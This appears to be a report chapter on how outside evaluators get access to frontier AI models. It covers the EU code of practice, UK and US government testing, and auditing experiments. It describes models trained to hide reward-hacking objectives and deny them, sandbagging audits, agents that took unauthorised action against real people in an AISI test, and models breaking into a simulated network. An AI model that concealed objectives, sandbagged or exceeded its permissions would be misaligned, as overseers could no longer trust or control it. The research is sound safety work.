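6. Describe the access and resources in a Model Report to the AI Office, explain the choice of evaluators, and attach their reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

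These duties could give evaluators much more than METR had when it tested o3, before the code existed, and complained of limited information. But the words "adequate" and "as appropriate" qualify most of them, and the developer is the first to judge what those words mean. The developer may also consider the security risks of deeper access, and must run background checks on contractors who might be able to read unreleased weights. It could reasonably offer only queries for a test of what a model knows about pathogens, but that would be harder to defend for a test of whether the model is hiding an ability.

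The appendix also bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Developers that signed the code in 2025 therefore accepted a limit similar to the one that industry groups opposed in 2026, when the Commission wanted the power to have logs disabled during its inspections. The two limits differ because a developer can record who connected to its servers, and when, without reading the tests.

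The confidentiality objection most clearly affects who qualifies as an evaluator. Someone who needs confidential information but refuses to protect it does not qualify, however expert they are. This rule is sensible for real secrets, but the appendix does not limit the other terms a developer may put in the agreement.

### The exemption for similar models

A developer does not need external evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the code presumes if the developer made that model. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks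 are unacceptable.

As an invented example, suppose that a developer has sold Model 4 since March 2026, after a full assessment, and now wants to release Model 4.1. The new version can operate a computer for several hours without supervision. The developer runs three short benchmarks, each with a margin of error of one point:

| Invented benchmark | Model 4 | Model 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70 | 70 |
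| Biology and chemistry | 52 | 51 |
| Cyberattacks | 38 | 47 |

Model 4 meets the conditions for a reference model. To claim the exemption for biological and chemical weapons, the developer must not foresee any materially different way Model 4.1 could cause such harm. Model 4.1's scores for general ability and for that risk must be no higher than Model 4's, apart from negligible error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially raise the risk. If all these conditions are met, no outsider has to test Model 4.1 for this risk.

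The exemption does not apply to cyberattacks, because the score is nine points higher and a model that works unsupervised could attack in new ways. It probably does not apply to loss of control either, because the model works unsupervised. The developer would therefore need external evaluators for some risks but not others.

Such an exemption is reasonable because developers update their models often, and a four-week outside test of every small update would delay useful fixes and occupy scarce evaluators. But the exemption depends on benchmarks that the developer chooses and runs itself. If both models score close to the maximum, their scores will not reveal a difference in ability. A short benchmark may also miss an ability that fine-tuning would bring out, which an external evaluator might look for.

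Outsiders may also never have examined the reference model. A model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without a report under the code. In the example, Model 4.1 could become the reference for Model 4.2 once its own assessment was complete, although nobody outside the company had tested it for biological risk. Appendix 2, which defines similarity, does not require developers to compare every version with the original, so ten small increases could add up to a large one.

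The code contains some protection against this. Developers must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and give the AI Office their justification for the comparison. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, developers have six months to find another or carry out the assessments they skipped. This protection depends heavily on the AI Office having enough people to check the claims. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

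### When nobody qualified can be found

The second exemption covers a developer that searches early, promptly notifies the evaluators it identifies, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The developer can then release the model without an external evaluation, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It must also explain in the Model Report why it failed to appoint an evaluator.

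Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could keep a safe model off the market. However, the developer writes the terms that candidates must accept, so it has some influence over whether the search succeeds. A public call would at least let outsiders see those terms, but the code gives this only as an example of how to search.

### How the requirement changed between drafts

The drafters disagreed with neither side entirely, and the requirement changed in every version:

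| Version | When outsiders had to assess a model before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent expert testing, with no listed exemptions |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | For a risk where the developer could not show that the model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise or information to assess it |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | For every systemic risk from 2 November 2025, unless the model was "safely derived" or similarly safe |
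| Final text, 10 July 2025 | For every systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe or the developer fails to find a qualified evaluator |

The European Commission announced the first draft in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The drafters left the main questions open, asking when outside assessment was appropriate and who would count as a suitable evaluator. Some respondents wanted stricter duties, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Developers said there were too few evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could turn into a system of prior approval. The notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) record these objections to outside assessment before release, but no complaint about trade secrets.

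The second draft answered them by limiting the duty to two situations. It also let developers rely on internal assessment if an honest search for external evaluators failed. It required evaluators to be independent of the developer, with conflict-of-interest policies to support this, and to be able to report results independently without retaliation.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) made outside assessment the default again. The second draft already required a developer to bring in outside assessors if it could not show that a new model added no risk, and the third draft mainly made this harder to show. The developer had to compare the new model with one it knew well, and the new model had to score no higher on any relevant benchmark and have no new capabilities.

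Some respondents had worried about having to work with outside evaluators who would not protect trade secrets. In their notes at this stage, the drafters, Oliver and colleagues, replied that a developer could refuse such evaluators, even if this left it without a qualified evaluator. They also added the grace period until November 2025 to give developers time to find one.

The final text dropped the grace period and lengthened the suggested public search from two weeks to 20 business days. But it was weaker in other respects, because it allowed minor increases in capability under the similarity exemption and reduced external evaluators' task from assessing systemic risks to evaluating the model. They can now do their job without reviewing the developer's wider reasoning about risk, a task closer to an auditor's.

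The final text also changed the right to publish. Its explicit protection against retaliation covers evaluators who study a model after its release, not those who test it beforehand. Developers must give an adequate number of these post-release evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Developers cannot normally delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release control publication of their reports only as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

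### What Google and Microsoft filed in Germany

Some of the lobbying behind these changes is visible in Germany's lobby register, where organisations file papers they send to parliament and the federal government. The entry from Google's German subsidiary, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers, four of them sent in February 2025. One of the February papers, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is marked confidential and was written for several unnamed developers. Another is a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which Google sent to the finance ministry.

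Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) records six papers that Microsoft's subsidiary sent to the economics ministry between December 2024 and June 2025. They included *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (10 February 2025) and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (8 April 2025).

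Both companies opposed compulsory third-party assessment. The joint paper proposed that outside assessment be optional, and encouraged only if the model might add risk and the developer lacked expertise. In April, Microsoft added a third condition, that qualified assessors be available. It argued that the AI Act allows internal testing, that the science of evaluation is immature and that few experts can assess these risks. As in 2023, it did not base its opposition to compulsory outside assessment on trade secrets.

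The joint paper called grey-box and white-box access a "red line" because of the possible effects on security and intellectual property, and proposed limiting outsiders to queries through an interface. Google likewise warned in its summary that compulsory assessments could expose "sensitive IP", but didn't explain how. The joint paper also overstated what the draft required. Under the second draft, signatories only had to work towards giving more evaluators grey-box and white-box access, after weighing the benefits against the security risks.

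The companies said that deeper access for evaluators might conflict with the code's security provisions, yet they asked the drafters to delete the measures protecting stored weights and controlling access to them. They argued that existing rules already protect intellectual property, including weights. If that protection makes new security rules unnecessary, developers should be able to extend it to a small number of evaluators working on their servers.

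The companies also wanted to stop evaluators from publishing results, saying that publication could discourage cooperation. This objection has little to do with trade secrets, since a confidentiality agreement can protect a training method and still let the evaluator report that a safeguard failed. A ban on publication would mainly protect developers from embarrassment, though it might also keep some dangerous details from becoming public.

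The trade secret complaints about documentation were more specific. The joint paper objected to giving exact parameter counts, describing each stage of training, and explaining how a model's architecture departs from standard practice. Microsoft's February paper made the same complaint about architecture and training, and one sentence was identical, so the two companies probably drew on a shared text. In April, Microsoft proposed giving ranges instead of precise data counts, and describing how design choices affect the model's behaviour instead of describing the design itself.

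These are plausible secrets, and a range may be enough for many regulatory purposes. The joint paper went further and suggested replacing the description of all tests and results with a general statement about testing. With so little detail, the AI Office could hardly check whether a model was as safe as its predecessor. The final safety chapter requires all results relevant to a systemic risk, plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

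Industry got the confidentiality condition and a looser exemption, but not a voluntary clause or a limit to queries. The software association BSA seemed more open to the final code and mentioned its protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

### The case for outside assessment by default

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written by Soder and Oueslati (2025) for interface, a think tank, responded to the industry. It argued that a developer sets and marks its own exam when nobody else tests its model, and that evaluators have so much freedom to choose methods that commercial interests could bias the result. It noted that EU law already requires outside assessment of very large online platforms and of some medical devices and machines.

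They also challenged the claim that compulsory assessment would hold back European innovation. Most European companies will build products on other firms' models, and small companies cannot make a large developer prove that its model is safe. An independent evaluation would give them information they could not obtain themselves. They considered the cost minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training.

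Soder and Oueslati accepted that evaluators were scarce but reached the opposite conclusion to Microsoft. They argued that a firm duty would give new evaluation organisations a reason to enter the market, and that a developer could be exempt if a four-week search found nobody. Their argument seems right in the long run, though early demand could be considerable. If ten developers each released two substantially new models a year, and each model had to be evaluated for four risks, they would need up to 80 evaluations a year, although one team might handle several risks at once.

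They proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators for competence, independence and integrity, so that developers could share sensitive details with people they trusted. The final text includes a search of about the length they wanted, but adds an exemption for similar models that their proposal did not have. In its own entry in the German register, the Future of Life Institute also called for compulsory testing by qualified, independent third parties. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the third draft for making it harder for developers to exclude themselves from outside assessment, but regretted that other safeguards had become weaker.

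### The code in practice

Appendix 3.5 left out accreditation, and nearly a year after the code's publication the AI Office was still deciding what to require of evaluators. On 12 June 2026, it invited experts to an online workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications, planned for 15 July. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people with experience of testing systemic risks or a strong record of work on governing such tests. The Act separately sets the requirements for experts whom the Commission itself appoints to inspect a model, and the workshop was not meant to cover those.

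The timing matters because the three qualifications that Appendix 3.5 lists for an "independent external evaluator" do not include independence. A common standard could, for example, set how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. It could also help with confidentiality if developers and evaluators no longer had to negotiate new security and secrecy terms for each model.

Published reports do not reliably show how often developers use the exemptions. A developer explains its reasons in the Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives unredacted. The public may get only a high-level summary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that even this need not be published for models that qualify as similarly safe. A developer that claims the similarly safe exemption for every risk can therefore release a model without using external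 evaluators or telling the public why.

Developers also describe some outside tests in the reports they publish with new models. These descriptions can show that an evaluator took part, but not necessarily that the evaluator had the access and time that Appendix 3.5 calls for. If a published report mentions no outside test for a particular risk, the developer may have claimed the similarity exemption, failed to find an evaluator, or received an evaluator's report that it had to keep confidential.

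## Testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States

The EU's code of practice leaves developers to find their own outside evaluators, but in Britain and the United States, government institutes test some models. This answers part of the confidentiality objection, because a public body does not sell a competing model and its staff must by law protect what companies show them. A US federal employee, for example, commits a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets without authority. Neither institute has the European Commission's power to demand access, so both depend on developers' cooperation. In 2026 the British institute's access also came to depend on the White House.

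### How the institutes get access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the government's science and technology department. It dates from 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

The British institute's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 it was renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to include President Trump's preferred term for AI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed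 to share details of their models with the centre. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to American reviews before release.

A government institute can test several companies' models on the same tasks. AISI did this with 70 short cybersecurity tasks, allowing five attempts at each. It found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. A developer can run its own tests on a rival's product, but the rival is unlikely to give it access to an unreleased model or switch off the safeguards.

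### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published its test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network (a "cyber range") called Zero Energy. According to its paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute wanted to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a way into a well-defended network on its own.

AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on defending computer networks, reviewed the design.

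Leaving out the planted path made a success more informative, because real company networks don't have one either. But nobody could be sure beforehand that the network had a way in, so if every model had failed, the institute would have struggled to tell whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

AISI included an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
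|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. That is a small number of runs, but the model's true success rate on this network is probably above 78 per cent. If the rate were 78 per cent and the runs were independent, twelve successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). It is less certain whether the result would carry over to other networks, because all 23 successes were on the same one.

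In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model in AISI's tests to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The model failed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The testers had capped the amount of text the model could process in a run, and its results were still improving at the cap, so the tests may have underestimated its abilities.

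The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected Zero Energy to hold much longer. According to Constantin, the staff had also not previously seen models in the institute's ranges form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's highest category of cyber risk. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that category if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is better evidence of the second ability than of the first because it is a single simulated network.

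The test had several limits. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. No security team watched the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

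The mistake is the hardest of these to allow for, because it made the task easier than the designers intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the network was still difficult. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other companies' models.

### What the testers had that customers lack

According to Constantin, AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, days before OpenAI put the model on sale. The institute also had versions of the models without their cyber safeguards, which normally include classifiers (automatic filters that look for signs of hacking). In an account of an earlier AISI test, OpenAI said the classifiers were off so that the testers could measure the models' underlying ability.

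Ordinary users get a model that often refuses requests. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get round its cyber safeguards, it refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with access only to the public versions might have ranked Astra below GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra is more capable, because it refuses more often.

This was still a form of black-box access, because testers can run a model against a simulated network without its weights, training data or source code. OpenAI therefore faced little risk that someone would copy the model, which is the most serious version of the confidentiality objection. The institute learned how capable an unreleased product was, which a competitor would have liked to know, but that information lost most of its commercial value within days, when the product went on sale.

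Queries were enough to prove that the two Astra models had a dangerous ability, but the failures are less conclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol probably failed because it lacked the ability, though this kind of test cannot completely rule out sandbagging. The test also provides no evidence about whether OpenAI can explain how its models work.

Giving testers a model without safeguards can also endanger people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the filters. The confidentiality objection does not cover this risk, and a secrecy agreement would not have reduced it. AISI disclosed the incident and published a technical report on it, so at least in this case it was willing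 to reveal something embarrassing about its own work.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a limited group of approved partners that use it to find security flaws. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing one of its models before release.

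Anthropic's brief public explanation, in its announcement, was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It did not complain about how AISI handles secrets, and it later declined to comment to Politico.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The policy may explain why Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, but the company did not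 confirm this.

The American argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is dangerous until defenders have fixed the flaws it finds, and wider access in the meantime adds to the risk. In June, the United States had gone further and temporarily used export restrictions to block foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Britain also has systems to defend, and a delay in AISI's tests could delay its warnings to British companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

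On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its access to models before their release after all. He said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest ones. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". OpenAI gave the institute an unreleased model the following month.

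The European Commission could fine a developer that refused an inspection under the AI Act, whereas AISI could only report that it had not tested the model. AISI also has a reason to avoid offending developers, because it needs their cooperation for future tests, though there is no sign that this has influenced its published results.

### The unpublished American framework

The United States set out its own plan for testing before release in an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Federal agencies had 60 days to carry out two tasks:

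- They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- They had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

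The order states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence. It does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work and need only consult the Commerce Department.

The government's access must come with appropriate terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure. These cover most of the ways an assessment could expose a secret, from stolen weights to an employee who takes knowledge to a rival. But the order only lists the subjects and leaves the terms to be set in the framework.

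O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. A year earlier, Google had warned the German government that compulsory outside assessments in Europe could expose its intellectual property. Its support for the American plan suggests that a developer's concern about secrets depends partly on who the assessor is and whether the developer can refuse. But the companies had good reason to stay friendly with the administration, so their praise is weak evidence that they thought their secrets were safe.

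Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but objected to the NSA director's wide discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, and gave the example of Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. A developer in that position might reasonably worry less about its information leaking to competitors than about what the government would do with it.

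The administration has not published the framework. In September, groups from the left and the right wrote to ask for its release, warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The test questions should stay secret because some might help attackers, among other good reasons. Secrecy about the rules is much harder to justify. The public could know which models qualify, who gets access and what happens after a worrying result without learning anything about a developer's methods. Publishing the rules would also help smaller developers, who may one day have to decide whether to take part.

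### Who checks the government's testers

In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer published reports on the safety of AI systems. The centre had also lost two directors. The government fired one within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

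Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

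The agency's report does not show that anyone has changed a finding. But because the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders could not tell if someone did. Confidentiality keeps a developer's methods from its competitors, but it also hides poor results and careless tests.

AISI's report on Zero Energy is good evidence that a government tester can publish a useful result without revealing much about the developer. It gives the number and cost of the runs, which model failed and what went wrong in the set-up, none of which would help a rival build GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers still have to trust the institute to some extent, because nobody without a similar version of the model can repeat the test. OpenAI could also accept the result easily, since it had already given the model its highest risk rating. A finding that contradicted what a developer had told its customers would be a harder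 test of the institute's independence.

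## Experiments on how much access an assessor needs

The UK AI Security Institute needed only queries to show that two OpenAI models could break into a network, but a query-only test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. To learn how much more an assessor could find with deeper access, researchers have planted faults in models and measured how often people or programs detect them under different conditions.

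### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game". They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams try to identify it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the system that grades a model's answers without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective, so the teams couldn't find it just by asking the model.

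Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues cite the game as evidence about access, because a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded and the team limited to queries did not.

But four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. The comparison also can't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data. That distinction may matter a great deal to a developer, who could let an assessor search the data in a secure room without giving them any access to the weights.

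Researchers who plant a fault know the right answer and can score the teams against it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Marks and colleagues used documents describing the behaviour to train it into the model. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would contain no such documents.

The game also included no innocent models, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed innocent models with ones that hid their abilities. The testers classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

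### Repeating the game with 56 models

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, to each show one of 14 behaviours. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

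The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour. Each tool was tested in 16 runs on each of the 56 models, for 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
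|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tester had chosen | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. One of them, introduced by Marks and colleagues, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in its replies may still reveal it when it imitates a user. One target model, for instance, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated people from other companies.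 The agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that used activations helped.

Tools that used activations helped with some models. When the agent could only chat with the target, it detected one model's scepticism about AI regulation in just one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, and in 14 with a second model trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

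The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained with documents and the weaker of the two concealment methods, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In the hardest group, the best tool of any kind improved on plain chat by only 2.1 points.

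The agent was part of the problem. In the model that faked solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked up features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this good clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Tools could also mislead the agent. A model altered to be more honest often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

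These results do not really contradict those of the earlier game. None of the agent's tools let it search the training data, which may be what the successful human teams needed most. A human expert, or one of the much stronger AI agents available by late 2026, might also learn more from the activations than Haiku 4.5 did. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a fault that arose naturally could be harder to find by any method.

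The best black-box tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. They need control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that show whose turn it is. A developer would have to open a special interface for the assessor, but it could keep the weights and activations to itself.

### Trading access for data and computing power

In a November 2026 paper, Goyal, Cen and Ho made the most systematic attempt so far to measure how much access helps an assessor. They argue that the debate has neglected the assessor's need for data and computing power, and that more of these might make up for less access. They therefore varied all three together.

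The researchers represented the assessor with a probe, a small neural network that receives information about a model and estimates whatever the assessor wants to know. Access determines what the probe receives: only the model's answers, the answers and raw scores, or both of these plus the activations of one or more layers. Data is the number of queries, or of recorded replies in the experiment on lies. Computing power is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. The researchers trained a probe for every combination of access, data and computing power, and ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

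They then looked for combinations that did equally well. If an assessor with 1,000 replies and no activations does as well as one with 100 replies and a layer of activations, then 900 extra replies can replace that layer. They call this an exchange rate. If no amount of data in the experiment closes the gap, then extra data can't replace the missing access, at least with that probe. Another method might do better with the same resources, so the results are a minimum for what an assessor could achieve.

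### Fairness is mostly a matter of counting

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. They measured the average error in the estimated gap.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 to 100 queries cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to every layer of the classifier cut it by only 1 to 3 points. These figures come from the best of the 64 runs, so a typical audit would do somewhat worse, but the number of queries clearly mattered most, followed by probe size and then layer access.

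A calculation by hand shows why. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and an assessor sends it 50 applications from men and 50 from women. Both approval rates are near one half. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimated gap from the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = √0.01 = 0.1.

If the model really approves 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the 10-point gap is no larger than the standard error, and the assessor could easily miss it. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the assessor needs *n* queries in each group, where 0.5 / *n* = 0.0001, so *n* = 5,000. That makes 10,000 queries in total, the same number Goyal and colleagues used to establish each classifier's true gap.

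An assessor with the weights could run the 10,000 queries on its own computer, but it would still have to run them, and it would need realistic applications, which the weights don't contain. The probe in the experiment can do somewhat better than plain counting because it was trained on more than 1,000 similar classifiers, though a real assessor would rarely have that many.

### A developer that answers a different question

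In the next task, the developer is dishonest. When an assessor asks for the model's decision on one application, the developer returns its decision on another. A bank could use this trick to make a biased model look fair.

For 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers chose each substitute to produce the opposite decision with about the same confidence and to resemble the original as closely as possible. The probe then judged whether each response was genuine. The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine response. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

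With the decision alone, the probe's AUROC was about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had, because a bare yes or no contains no information about which application produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding the raw score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because that layer still carries details of the application that later layers have discarded. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to some of the internals.

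So data could not replace access here, but even full access brought the average to only about 0.7. The result also depends on how careful the cheat is. In a side experiment, the researchers simply picked the most similar application with the opposite decision. Such applications tend to be borderline cases, so their raw scores were close to zero, which was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

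In the experiment, the activations really came from the model, although for the wrong application. In a real audit, a developer willing to fake a decision might fake the activations as well. Goyal and colleagues reply that convincing activations for many layers are harder to invent than a single answer, but an assessor would need many samples and a good enough probe to notice the inconsistency. It may be easier to query the public product as an ordinary customer and compare the answers, at least when the developer can't recognise the assessor's account.

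### Detecting lies

For the third task, the researchers used four language models with public weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. In each one, the user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. One model, told to deceive, replied that Bishkek was not a city but "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right.

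The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. It could also receive a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its reply, and then the activations of up to six layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

With 100 replies to learn from and the largest probe, the average AUROC over the four models was 0.70 from the text alone, 0.73 with the word probabilities, and 0.92 with a single layer of activations. The other five layers together added less than 0.02. With 3,000 replies, the corresponding scores were 0.86, 0.90 and 0.98. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

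On average, then, 30 times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. The average conceals large differences between the models, however:

| Model | 100 replies, with one layer of activations | 3,000 replies, with word probabilities but no activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 70B | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.98 | 0.88 |

For Mistral, about 1,000 replies alone were as useful to an assessor as 100 replies with access to a layer, a ratio of ten to one. For Gemma, the ratio was about thirty to one. For Qwen, even 3,000 replies alone were far less useful than 100 with the layer. A rule that set the same level of access for all developers would therefore require too much access from some and too little from others, and nobody could tell which without first studying the model with full access.

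### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

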